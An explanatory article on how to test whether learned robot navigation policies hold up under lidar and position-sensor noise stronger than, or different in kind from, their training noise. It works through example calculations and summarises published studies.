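# Testing whether a robot navigation policy withstands more sensor noise than it was trained on

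## What the test asks and why noise beyond the training range is a separate question

A navigation policy is a learned function that turns sensor readings and a goal direction into motion commands for a mobile robot. Developers usually train one in simulation by reinforcement learning: the policy tries out commands, gains reward for progress toward the goal and loses reward for collisions, and an algorithm adjusts it to favor commands that earn more reward. Simulated sensors are error-free by default, so developers add artificial errors of a limited size and kind, and the policy learns to drive despite them. The real robot's sensor may be worse. To test this case, a tester runs the trained policy, without further training, at noise levels or with kinds of noise that were absent from its training, and records how well it drives.

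Navigation policies commonly take input from a lidar, a depth camera, software that estimates the robot's position, or some combination of these. A lidar sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits a surface. A depth camera produces an image in which each pixel holds a distance. *RangeNav* (2026) uses a lidar and a policy trained only in simulation. Its lidar detects obstacles and openings outside the view of a front-facing depth camera, and it does not depend on lighting. A separate program estimates the robot's position from the lidar and motion sensors, so a lidar error can affect the steering through both the policy's lidar input and the position estimate.

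Tests are divided into episodes, each a single attempt to reach one goal. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical definition, in which an episode ends when the robot comes within 0.2 m of the goal, hits an obstacle or a wall, or reaches the 50-second time limit. These endings are success, collision and timeout, and researchers usually measure how well a policy drives by the share of episodes that end in each.

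### How an error travels round the loop

Observation noise is error added to what the policy receives, while the true state of the world stays as it was. Write oₜ for the reading that a perfect sensor would give at time step t, εₜ for the error and g for the goal direction. The policy π then issues the command

aₜ = π(oₜ + εₜ, g).

The robot carries out aₜ from its true position, and the next reading, oₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁, comes from wherever that command takes it. A robot that misjudges a wall therefore ends up somewhere else and has to act on what it senses there, unlike a program that labels photographs, whose mistakes have no effect on the next photograph.

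Some errors cancel on the way round this loop and others do not. Take an invented robot that carries a lidar and tries to hold the centre line of a corridor. Let y be its true distance from the line, and suppose that at each step it corrects one fifth of the distance it reads:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.2 (yₜ + εₜ).

If each step brings an independent error with standard deviation σ, the robot wanders around the line with a standard deviation of σ/3, because later corrections undo most of each error. Noise of 6 cm therefore produces 2 cm of wandering. If the error is instead a constant 6 cm, the robot settles 6 cm off the line, because that is where its reading is zero and it stops correcting. Gentler corrections would further reduce the wandering but not the constant offset. Errors can also build up. A position estimate that adds up measured movements carries every past error forward, and a robot that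 has strayed toward a door frame has less room for the next error.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this difference between a single reading and a whole run on simulated robot arms, not mobile robots. The policies learned from human demonstrations in which the object's reported position had independent noise, and they learned to discount that report. On recorded states from one task, with 12 mm of training noise, one type of policy responded to a shift in the reading only 23% as strongly as a policy trained without noise. But when the policies drove the arm themselves and the reading had a constant offset, all 15 policies that passed the study's preset checks followed the offset more closely than their discounting on recorded states predicted, and 8 followed it fully. Until the gripper touches the object, a constant offset looks exactly like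 the object being somewhere else. In the same way, a lidar with a constant error puts a corridor wall in the wrong place. A robustness test therefore has to run complete episodes, because the response to single noisy readings can look much safer than the resulting driving.

### Why developers train with noise, and why the range has an edge

Adding noise in training is one part of domain randomization, the practice of training a policy on many varied versions of a simulation. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new set of parameters, which may include masses, lighting and sensor noise, and the policy has to cope with them. Researchers hope that real-world conditions will fall within the range of these variations.

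Training with noise and other disturbances works well enough that few developers would leave it out. *NavRL++* (2026) exposed a navigation policy trained in a clean simulation to input noise, perception failures and delays, and the policy drove substantially worse. Fine-tuning with such disturbances restored most of the lost performance. Steinmetz and colleagues trained a network to map obstacles from cameras mounted in the room, with most of the randomization switched off. They scored each map by dividing the area where predicted and true obstacles overlap by their combined area. On new rooms with noisy inputs, the network's final score was 0.570, compared with 0.909 for a fully randomized network. Its score on its own training images had risen to 0.898, so the training results did not reveal the problem.

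One reason not to train with enormous noise is that it may make the policy worse under normal conditions. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) found that training against deliberate disturbances improved navigation when sensors were noisy or failed, but generally made it worse when they worked. A year later, Danesh and colleagues still saw no clear guidance on how to design the randomization. In practice, someone picks a range with an upper limit.

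A good result within the training range is easy to mistake for a general one. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) added independent Gaussian noise to each of 64 lidar readings in both training and testing, and compared how several learning methods performed as the noise increased. This is a fair test of which method learns best from noisy data, but it doesn't show how any of the resulting policies would perform with a sensor noisier than the one it was trained on.

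Training maximizes average reward over episodes with noise levels in the training range. The policy's behavior at noise levels outside that range doesn't affect this average, so training doesn't directly shape it. Two policies can therefore earn the same score at every level inside the range and behave quite differently beyond it.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses the term interpolation when the test environments resemble those seen in training, and extrapolation when they lie outside the training distribution. The study varied physical properties, not sensor noise, in six simulated control tasks. For a pendulum, for example, the ordinary range of lengths was 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme range was 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the average success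 rate was 78% for policies trained and tested in one fixed environment, 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation. On a one-legged hopping robot, the same three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

The 48% is a geometric mean over three pairings of training and test environments, and in two of them the policy had trained without any variation. The researchers also chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained in the fixed environment would fail in the extreme one. The figure is therefore not a forecast. Only the ordering carries over, and it doesn't show how much results differ between tasks. With another algorithm, for example, pole balancing lost only about six points between interpolation and extrapolation.

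Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the definitions more exact. They use "context" for the setting that stays fixed during an episode and distinguishes one version of the environment from another. Training uses one set of contexts and testing another. For sensor noise, the context can be the noise level σ, with training covering every value from 0 to a maximum, the training edge. Testing at a level within that range is interpolation, and testing above the edge is extrapolation. When two or more factors vary, a policy may have been trained with a noisy lidar in some episodes and a noisy position estimate in others, but never both at once. Kirk and colleagues call testing it on both, each at a familiar level, combinatorial interpolation.

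They also rank these cases by expected difficulty. Going further along an ordered scale, such as noise level, should be easier than moving to a new member of an unordered set, such as a new kind of noise, and difficulty should increase with each additional factor outside its training range. For any kind of extrapolation, they see no reason to expect policies from standard methods to respond correctly to values absent from training. Later protocols keep the same distinctions. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) adds a mixed test, with one factor inside its training range and one outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) reports separate scores for the training contexts, other contexts from the same range, and contexts outside it.

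Recent measurements partly support the ranking, but they show policies extrapolating better than the survey's warning suggests. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies for simulated bodies mostly kept earning high returns when one physical parameter, such as friction or mass, exceeded the training maximum, but their returns dropped sharply when two did. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 1 cm of noise on the estimated positions of two parts. At 3 cm, its performance, measured by the reward for bringing the parts together, stayed above 60%. With large constant offsets, however, the policy did worse in one of the tasks than a version that received no information about the parts' positions.

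The camera system of Steinmetz and colleagues shows both outcomes in a single network. Errors in the reported camera pose four times as large as in training lowered the map score only from 0.912 to 0.873. Training had also covered camera positions up to 2.0 m from the middle of the room. With the camera at 2.5 m, the score was still 0.88, but at 3.0 m it fell to 0.48. This second test varied camera position rather than noise, and both tests measured a map score rather than a success rate. Even so, anyone who had tested only pose errors, or had stopped at 2.5 m, would have concluded that the network was robust.

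### Three causes of failure

A policy can fail beyond its training range for at least three reasons, and each requires a different repair.

The noise may have destroyed the information that the task needs. The invented robot drives down its corridor through thick dust towards a box in its way. The dust scatters the lidar beams so badly that the sensor returns the same distances whether or not the box is there. No policy, however well trained, could steer round the box using those readings. The best it could do is stop, which would end the episode in a timeout.

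Sensor noise often removes only part of the information about a distance, and a robot can recover some of it by taking more readings. If each independent reading has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has an error of σ/√n. A robot that stands still and takes 16 readings with 40 cm of noise can therefore measure a distance to within about 10 cm, which is enough to tell a box from a wall half a metre behind it. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every reading.

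In a second corridor, the air is clear and the way is empty, but the lidar is twice as noisy as anything in training. A straight line fitted through the scattered readings would place each wall accurately, so the information is still there. Even so, the robot swerves and scrapes the wall. Its network has never received readings this scattered, and nothing in training determined how it should respond to them. The problem here is unfamiliar input, and a comparison policy trained at the higher noise level would probably have driven straight through.

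The third corridor ends in a narrow doorway. The robot's estimate of the opening's position is right on average but off by several centimetres at any given moment. The robot goes in at full speed and clips the frame. Slowing down would have given it more readings before it reached the door. But full speed always worked with the mild noise in training, so the policy never learned what to do when the estimate is uncertain.

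This last failure can occur even if the network interprets its input well, so more accurate perception in the network would not fix it. In *When to Localize?* (2024), a learned planner had to choose when to spend effort working out its position, under a limit on the risk of failure. It did so along the whole path, more often near obstacles, and its success rate stayed roughly steady as observation noise grew. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) reports that simulated agents that ignored their own uncertainty made costly errors as noise rose, while extra observation helped agents avoid disaster even in very noisy settings. The robot must also have a cautious action available. Steinmetz and colleagues gave their robot only three commands (forward at 0.30 m/s, turn left and turn right), so it could not have driven slowly through a doorway, whatever it had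 learned.

The second and third corridors look alike because both end with the robot against a wall. Uncertainty estimates can help somewhat to tell the causes apart. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separated aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Aleatoric uncertainty roughly corresponds to the dusty corridor, and epistemic uncertainty to the ragged walls. In that paper, switching to conservative collision avoidance when the policy was uncertain reduced collisions in disturbed environments, which addresses the third cause.

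Danesh and colleagues later used disagreement among several networks to detect unfamiliar conditions. A walking robot's policy trained with up to 1 kg of body mass added or removed failed this check, although it walked steadily in simulation. After further training with up to 3 kg, the policy passed, and the real robot carried a 3 kg load on three kinds of floor without failure. This study also varied mass rather than sensor noise, and this kind of check needs sample data from the place where the robot will work.

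### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know why a policy fails as much as whether it fails, because each cause has a different fix. If the sensor readings lack information the policy needs, the fix is a better sensor. If the input is unfamiliar, training on a wider range of noise may fix it. If the policy never slows down, it may need a different reward or a slower gear. A developer who sees only a falling success rate could spend weeks on the wrong fix.

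More narrowly, a buyer needs to know whether the noise at their site lies inside the training range and, if not, how far beyond it anyone has tested the policy, and with which kind of noise. The developer's simulation assumed a particular sensor in a particular condition, but the buyer may have a cheaper lidar, a dustier building or a mount that has been bumped.

Safety assessors often have to judge evidence about a policy that its developer wants to keep improving. Kirk and colleagues expect verification and auditing to be expensive in high-stakes uses, and they point out that each policy update will probably require both again. An extrapolation test will probably need repeating too, because its result applies only to the policy tested. Training does so little to control behaviour beyond the training range that a retrained policy may fail at a noise level where the earlier version passed.

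## Describing the noise the policy was trained on

A tester needs a record of the training noise range to choose a noise level beyond it. The description should cover the errors that the simulator added to the readings and everything that happened to the readings between that point and the network. The test has to add its stronger noise at the same point, because noise added earlier or later reaches the network in a different form. Papers leave out many of these details, so the training code and settings files are better sources when they are available.

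The calculations from here on use one invented robot, the example robot. It is a disc with a radius of 0.30 m and a lidar at its center that takes 20 distance readings at each time step. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew a noise level σ uniformly between 0 and 0.10 m. At every step, it added an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each reading. The training range is therefore independent Gaussian noise with σ from 0 to 0.10 m, and the training edge is 0.10 m.

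### The kind of noise and its level

Gaussian errors have no upper limit, while uniform errors stop at a fixed bound. With σ at 0.10 m, about 4.6% of the example robot's readings are wrong by more than 0.20 m. If the simulator had drawn uniform errors with the same standard deviation, all of them would have fallen within ±0.173 m (the bound is √3 times the standard deviation). A tester who replaces uniform training noise with Gaussian noise of equal standard deviation therefore exposes the policy to some errors larger than any in training.

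A bound is easy to confuse with a standard deviation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) gives position noise of ±0.03 m for a robot boat trained to collect floating waste. If 0.03 m is the bound of a uniform distribution, the standard deviation is 0.017 m, and a test with a standard deviation of 0.03 m has 1.7 times the training noise. If 0.03 m is already the standard deviation, the same test only matches the training noise.

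The level may also vary with what the sensor measures. The simulated lidar in *DCLP++* (2026) has a uniform error of up to 0.01 m plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1% of the true distance. The combined error has a standard deviation of about 0.012 m for a wall 1 m away and 0.10 m for a wall 10 m away. If a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 m to every reading, it only matches the training noise at 10 m, but it is almost nine times as large at 1 m, where collisions happen. This lidar also measures how fast surfaces approach, and the simulator added no noise to those speeds, so any noise in them is more than the policy was trained on.

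A description of the noise's size and distribution can still omit the property that matters most. The policies in *VLD* (2025) steer by an estimate of the distance to the goal. Some trained on the true distance plus time-correlated errors that didn't depend on the scene. Others trained on errors that depended on the robot's viewpoint, as the errors of a camera-based estimate do. On two sets of simulated buildings, the first group succeeded in 94.4% and 94.5% of episodes with its own training signal, but in only 4.9% and 11.5% when the researchers substituted a real camera-based estimate. The second group did worse with its own training signal, but succeeded in 58.7% and 76.2% of episodes after the same substitution. The substitution may have changed the size of the errors as well as their kind, so these results don't isolate the effect of either. Still, a standard deviation and a correlation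 time alone would not have described the difference between the two groups' training noise. *BCNav* (2026), whose robot drives toward sounds, modelled its training noise on measured direction errors.

### Fixed or drawn, once or at every step

Some simulators use a single noise level throughout training. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), each of 32 lidar readings has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 m. Strictly speaking, the training range is then a single noise level, so a noise-free scan also lies outside it. The example robot trained on noise levels down to zero, so its training range includes noise-free scans.

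When the noise level varies, the description should include how the simulator sampled it. Sampling uniformly from 0 to 0.10 m puts half of the example robot's episodes below 0.05 m and only a tenth above 0.09 m. The policy has therefore trained relatively little near 0.10 m, and its performance may already be declining there.

How often the simulator redraws the errors matters at least as much as their size. Errors redrawn at every step are independent noise, but an error kept for the whole episode is a bias, which does not average out. A table of settings can list both with the same symbol and number.

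Each policy in a comparison needs its own description of its training noise, and so does each sensor. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) tested four networks with cameras or lidar switched off. Two had trained with random camera and lidar dropout and two had not, so the test condition was much closer to the first pair's training. One policy can also have several training ranges, as the camera system of Steinmetz and colleagues did for pose errors and camera positions.

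### Why the range concerns the whole scan

Errors of 0.20 m or more on a single beam were common in the example robot's training, so noise of 0.20 m may not look new at first. At the highest noise level used in training, 0.20 m is two standard deviations, and about 61% of 20-beam scans contain at least one error that large. Averaged over all of training, including the quiet episodes, such an error occurs about once every eight scans.

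But the network receives all 20 readings together, so the comparison has to be between whole scans. Treat the 20 errors as one vector and take its length:

L = √(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε₂₀²).

For independent Gaussian errors, L has a mean of about 4.42σ and a standard deviation of about 0.70σ. At the training edge, where σ = 0.10 m, L is therefore about 0.44 m, give or take 0.07 m. At σ = 0.20 m, L is about 0.88 m, roughly six standard deviations above the mean at the edge. A total error that large would occur at the edge in about one scan in a hundred million. Ten million training steps, all at the edge, would have less than a one in ten chance of including such a scan.

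This is because large errors rarely occur on many beams at once. At the edge of the training range, one beam in twenty may be off by 0.20 m while the others are off by much less. At σ = 0.20 m, about a third of the beams in a typical scan are off by more than that. Uniform training noise with the same standard deviation could never produce an error vector as long as those typical at σ = 0.20 m. Even if all 20 errors reached their bound at once, the vector's length would be only 0.77 m.

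The gap also widens with the number of beams. For n beams, doubling σ moves the typical length by about 1.4√n standard deviations. If all errors had the same σ, doubling it would move the typical length by about 33 standard deviations for the 540 beams of *DCLP++*, and raising it by 10% would move the length by more than three. Twice the training noise is therefore a more unusual input for a robot with a dense lidar than for one with 20 beams.

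The calculation shows only that exposure to errors of this size during training does not necessarily prepare the policy for noise at σ = 0.20 m. The network receives each error already combined with the true distance, although errors can leave traces, such as a flat wall that looks ragged. The calculation does not predict a crash, because a network that in effect averages neighboring readings may still drive well at that noise level.

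### What happens between the sensor and the network

Few policies receive raw sensor readings. Software usually shortens, filters, combines or rescales them first, and each of these operations can change the noise.

Suppose the example robot's 20 readings come from a lidar with 180 beams, and that the software passes on the smallest distance in each group of nine. This is a cautious choice, since it keeps the nearest obstacle. But the smallest of nine noisy readings is usually one with a negative error. If all nine beams hit a wall at the same distance, the result is too short by about 1.5σ on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6σ. Noise with a mean of zero has turned into a bias. At σ = 0.10 m, every wall seems 15 cm closer than it is. In a doorway 0.90 m wide, the frame is 0.45 m from the middle of the robot on each side, but it reads as 0.30 m, which is exactly the robot's radius.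 At σ = 0.20 m, the frame appears to be inside the robot. (The bias shrinks where the nine beams hit surfaces at clearly different distances, because the nearest surface then supplies the minimum almost every time.)

The example robot trained with zero-mean noise added to its 20 final readings. A tester who instead adds noise of 0.10 m to the 180 beams doesn't reproduce the edge of the training noise range, because the final readings then jitter less than they did in training and have an offset that was never present in training. If the robot fails, the tester could easily mistake the cause.

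Even halving the number of lidar rays can change the noise in the policy's input, depending on the method. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) uses a lidar with 3,200 rays around the full circle, and its policy receives 1,200 rays covering 270°. That arc contains 2,400 of the original rays, so the reduction is two to one. Taking every second ray leaves the noise unchanged. Averaging neighboring pairs cuts its standard deviation, σ, by about 30%, and keeping the nearer reading of each pair adds a bias of about −0.56σ.

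Clipping matters at both ends of the lidar's range. The example robot touches any obstacle that comes within 0.30 m of its center, so before contact a reading falls below zero only if its error is below −0.30 m. When the robot is just touching a wall, this happens to about one reading of that wall in 740 at the highest noise level used in training and one in 15 at σ = 0.20 m. Clipping at zero, which had almost no effect during training, therefore starts to alter readings in the test.

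Readings at the maximum range may have no noise at all, depending on whether noise is added before or after distances are capped. *NavRL++* caps its distances to static obstacles at 4 m. If noise of 0.20 m is added before the cap, a wall 6 m away still reads as 4 m every time. If it is added afterwards, readings vary even in directions with no obstacle, and some exceed the maximum. The lidar model in the *IR-SIM* navigation simulator (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) caps each reading at the maximum range and has no term for range errors. Anyone who adds noise to its output is therefore adding it after the cap and has to decide whether to cap the result again, a choice that should match the training code in an extrapolation test.

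The effect of sensor noise is harder to work out when a learned encoder compresses the readings. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) reduces each camera image to 64 by 64 pixels and then to 32 numbers, from which a small network picks the command. Díez and Aznar argue that this discards fine detail such as surface texture and keeps the layout of the corridor. If so, the compression would remove much of the pixel noise before it reached the controller, but noise added to the 32 numbers would reach it in full. *RangeNav* also places a pretrained encoder between the lidar and the policy, and keeps it frozen during policy training. Adding noise to the encoder's output is not equivalent to adding it to the lidar readings, because the encoder may turn independent errors into related ones.

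Many policies also receive past readings, either as a stack of recent frames or through the network's memory, and can use them to average out independent noise. The tester should therefore add an error to each reading once, when it arrives, and leave that error unchanged as the reading moves back through the stack. Code that redraws the noise for the whole stack at every step gives the same reading a different error each time, which makes the noise easier to average out than on a real robot.

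Giving a policy memory can greatly affect its performance. In *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only the policy with past observations completed a curved row, while the version without them drove 6.3 m on average before failing. *NavRL++* fine-tuned two networks with the same disturbances. Success under these disturbances rose from 90.5% to 94.1% for the network that received two seconds of history on moving obstacles and its own motion, but fell from 92.9% to 77.3% for the network that received only the current step. The networks also differ in other ways, so history may not explain the whole gap, but policies trained on the same range of disturbances clearly don't always benefit equally.

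The last operation is often normalization, in which the software subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a standard deviation. During training, the software may keep updating the mean and standard deviation from incoming data. The tester has to freeze both at their final training values. Otherwise the normalization adapts to the stronger noise during the test, and the policy changes slightly between the first episode and the last.

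Recording the network's input twice at each simulator step, once from clean readings and once from readings with the training noise, catches most mistakes in this chain. The difference between the two inputs is the noise the network received. Its mean, standard deviation and correlation between readings and between steps describe the training range at the network's input. Repeating the measurement under test conditions shows what has changed.

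### What a paper has to report

A reader needs the seven items in the table below to reconstruct a training range from a paper. *NavRL++* trained its policy for drones and four-legged robots. *REBot* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot to dodge fast-moving objects, a narrower task than driving to a goal.

| Item | *NavRL++* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with noise | Obstacle distances, states of moving obstacles, robot's own state | Joint positions and speeds, rotation speed, gravity direction, height |
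| Kind of noise | Gaussian with zero mean | Uniform |
| Level, with units | "Empirically determined", no values | Bounds for every input, such as ±0.1 m for height |
| Fixed or drawn level | Not stated | Fixed bounds |
| When errors are redrawn | Not stated | Unclear |
| Point of entry and later operations | Processed inputs; order relative to the 4 m cut not stated | Observations; later scaling not stated |
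| Other disturbances | Missed obstacles (30%), input delays up to 0.1 s, action delays up to 0.04 s, varied control response | Friction, added mass |

*NavRL++* gives exact figures for almost everything except the sensor noise. Input noise lowered the success rate of a policy trained without disturbances by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, but a reader can't judge that result without knowing the noise level. The same drop would be impressive at 20 cm of noise and worrying at 2 cm. The robustness tests also used the same disturbances as the fine-tuning, so they don't show how the fine-tuned policy handles disturbances beyond those it was trained on. The researchers planned to publish their code, which could supply the missing values.

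Xu and colleagues report every bound, but they write that the simulator samples the randomized parameters at the start of each episode, which, taken literally, makes the height error a constant offset of up to 10 cm. If the simulator instead redraws the error at every step, the policy only had to cope with jitter of about 6 cm, most of which averages out. A tester without the code would have to treat a constant offset as untested. The settings also list an obstacle position of ±0.4 m among the physical properties of the simulated world, though it is easy to misread as sensor noise. The researchers assume that the robot receives the obstacle's position accurately, so the training range for noise is zero for the most important input in this task.

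## Choosing which kinds of noise to test

A tester who raises the example robot's noise from 0.10 m to 0.20 m and then to 0.40 m changes only the typical size of the errors. The errors still follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, they are still independent from beam to beam and from step to step, and a scan still arrives at every step. A real lidar can break any of these conditions without having larger errors overall. For example, a badly calibrated lidar may measure every distance as 0.10 m too long.

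That offset is no larger than the errors the example robot trained on. Twenty errors of 0.10 m form a vector 0.45 m long, and the typical length at the training edge is 0.44 m. But the pattern is new, because twenty independent errors all have the same sign in only about one scan in 520,000, whereas a badly calibrated lidar produces this pattern in every scan. Sensor errors can therefore leave the training range without getting larger, and a policy that tolerates much more of its training noise may still fail when the errors change in another way.

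### A rule for each kind

In the table, zᵢ,ₜ is a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each beam i and step t. All beams at step t share uₜ, a draw from the same distribution.

| Kind | Rule for the error ε | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | εᵢ,ₜ = σ zᵢ,ₜ | Electronic noise |
| Bias | εᵢ,ₜ = b, with one draw of b per episode | Bad calibration |
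| Slow drift | εₜ = εₜ₋₁ + s uₜ, starting at 0 | A position estimate that adds up movements |
| Time-correlated noise | εᵢ,ₜ = ρ εᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) σ zᵢ,ₜ | Smoothing in the sensor's software |
| Errors shared between beams | εᵢ,ₜ = σ (√c uₜ + √(1 − c) zᵢ,ₜ) | Vibration |
| Outliers | With probability p, replace a reading with a false distance | Dust, glass |
| Dropout | With probability q, discard a scan and substitute something else | Lost messages |
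| Blackout | From a chosen step onward, discard every scan | A broken cable |

For a bias, the sign matters as much as the size. If b is positive, the example robot perceives every wall as farther away than it is and may hit one. If b is negative, a doorway looks too narrow, and the robot may wait in front of it until time runs out. A single success rate over both signs mixes these two failures, so it is better to test each sign separately. The tester also has to decide whether to keep the ordinary noise on. In their offset test, Pei and colleagues added a constant shift per episode to the same Gaussian noise.

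Drift grows with time. If each step adds an independent error with standard deviation s, the drift after t steps has standard deviation s√t. With s = 0.5 cm, that is 5 cm after 100 steps and 10 cm after 400. Because drift is larger on longer routes, a report should give the drift at the end of a typical episode as well as s.

The rule for time-correlated noise produces first-order autoregressive noise. Each error keeps a share ρ of the previous one, and the factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the standard deviation at σ. Without that factor, the errors would be 2.3 times as large at ρ = 0.9, and the tester couldn't tell whether a failure came from their size or their persistence. The error at the first step should also have standard deviation σ, because a sequence that starts at zero has too little noise at first.

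Time-correlated noise has to be added while the robot is driving, so that it can affect where the robot goes. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added autoregressive noise to trajectories that trained policies had already completed. That was reasonable for testing a score that detects such noise, but it cannot show whether the noise would make a robot hit a wall.

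A network can smooth independent errors by combining neighboring beams, but this works less well when beams share errors. The average of all 20 beams has an error of 0.22σ if their errors are independent, but 0.72σ if the correlation between any two beams' errors is 0.5.

A tester who adds outliers has to choose where they appear and whether they read too short or too long. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, simulated a small race car that had to overtake a slower one. In 0%, 20% or 40% of scans, their code set 12% of the beams in a 40° cone ahead of the car to 0.10 m, as if something stood just in front of the bumper. They tested a planner that checked possible paths against the scan and a learned policy that blended the commands of two simple controllers. As false readings became more common, the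 planner's success rate fell faster than the learned policy's, and the planner failed mainly by running out of time or coming too close to an obstacle. False long readings, which hide real obstacles, would probably have caused more collisions.

Every run in that sweep also had 5 cm of Gaussian noise, a 200 ms delay and a 30% chance of losing each scan. The results therefore show the added effect of false readings on an already impaired lidar, but not the separate effects of the noise, the delay or the lost scans. The delay is worth testing separately because Gaussian noise can't reproduce its effect at any value of σ. At 0.5 m/s, a scan that is 200 ms old places a wall ahead 10 cm too far away, but the error disappears when the robot stops.

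The result of a dropout test depends on what replaces the missing data. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel repeated the last valid scan, while *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* set the images of disabled cameras to zero. For lidar, the meaning of a zero depends on how the network encodes distance. The network in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* receives each distance r as 1 − r/8, so a zero means free space out to 8 m, whereas it would mean contact in a network that receives plain distances. The tester should substitute whatever the real robot's software would send when data is missing.

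The length of gaps in the sensor data also matters. If each scan has an independent 30% chance of loss, the average gap lasts 1.4 scans, but a loose connector can interrupt the data for seconds. A tester can simulate longer gaps by making a working sensor fail with probability f at each scan and a failed sensor recover with probability r. The average gap lasts 1/r scans, and the sensor is down for a share f/(f + r) of the time. With f = 0.021 and r = 0.05, the robot still loses about 30% of its scans, but in gaps that average 20 scans.

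In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, the effect of a camera blackout depended on its timing. The network reached the goal in 96.6% of episodes with the cameras and lidar working, and in 89.6% when the cameras were blacked out for half of every four-second cycle. Success fell to 65.2% when the cameras failed permanently at the start, but was 87.6% when they failed six seconds into the 12-second limit. Some robots may already have been close to the goal by then, so testers should report when a blackout begins.

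Spare sensors also help. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), a flying robot that lost camera coverage during its run succeeded in 74% of runs with a two-camera layout and 92% with four cameras. Its collision rate was 15% with two cameras and 5% with four.

Some errors fit none of these rules because they depend on what the robot is looking at. *VLD* used a learned model to simulate the errors in its camera-based distance estimates. The researchers ran the estimator on pairs of simulated views and trained a small network to predict the distribution of its outputs. The network's inputs were 13 numbers describing how much of the goal image was in view and how the camera's position and direction differed from those of the goal image. The simulator then drew each noisy distance from the predicted distribution. A tester with access to the real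 estimator can generate test noise the same way.

### How much of the error averaging removes

Suppose a policy in effect averages its last n readings of a distance, and the errors follow the autoregressive rule. The average then has an error with standard deviation

(σ/√n) · √(1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ), with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1.

With ρ = 0, the error of the average is σ/√n, or 0.32σ over 10 steps. With ρ = 0.9, the sum is 3.14 and the error over 10 steps is 0.85σ. Reducing that error to 0.32σ would take about 180 steps.

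At a σ of 0.10 m, the highest noise level the example robot was trained on, averaging over ten steps therefore leaves an error of 3.2 cm from independent noise and 8.5 cm from time-correlated noise. Independent noise would need a σ of 0.27 m to leave 8.5 cm, so for a policy that averages over ten steps, changing the correlation alone increases the error as much as nearly tripling the noise level. Likewise, the robot that wandered 2 cm around the center line of its corridor would wander 5 cm if its errors were the same size but ρ were 0.9.

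Independent noise can sometimes be a harder test than time-correlated noise. For example, a policy may estimate a moving obstacle's speed from the difference between two successive scans. Independent errors give this difference a standard deviation of 1.41σ, while errors with ρ = 0.9 largely cancel and leave 0.45σ. A policy that has to avoid pedestrians could therefore handle correlated errors well but struggle with independent ones, so testing with one kind of noise doesn't show how the policy handles the other.

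### Drones that tolerated noise but not bias

*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (Joshi, Kapur and Kandath, 2023) compared how noise and bias affected the same policies. A simulated drone flew at constant height past up to three obstacles and had to come within 0.10 m of a goal. Its policy received the distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle along each of two axes. The researchers added errors to the drone's estimated position, so the goal and the obstacle appeared to shift together.

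In one study, researchers trained three policies, one each with independent Gaussian noise of σ = 0, 0.1 and 1.0 m. They tested each policy with noise up to σ = 3.0 m and with biases up to 0.3 m on both axes, using 1,000 episodes per setting.

| Training noise | Success without noise | Success as σ rises | Success as bias rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 60% | Near 0% at 2.0 m | 0% at about 0.16 m |
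| 0.1 m | About 72% | 76% at 0.5 m, 56% at 3.0 m | Steady to 0.11 m, then a sudden drop |
| 1.0 m | Near 0% | 50% at 0.3 m, then a slow decline | Near 0% throughout |

(The text of the paper prints some of the biases ten times too large. The values here follow its figure captions and the range it tested.)

The policy trained with noise of σ = 0.1 m kept most of its success at thirty times that noise, but its success rate fell sharply when the bias was barely larger than σ. Testing it only with more noise would have made it look extremely robust. In 2026, the robot hand of Pei and colleagues showed a similar weakness to offsets in one of its two tasks.

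The policy trained at 1.0 m almost never reached the goal when given an accurate position, which lay outside its training range. Testers should therefore include a noise-free run even when they are studying stronger noise.

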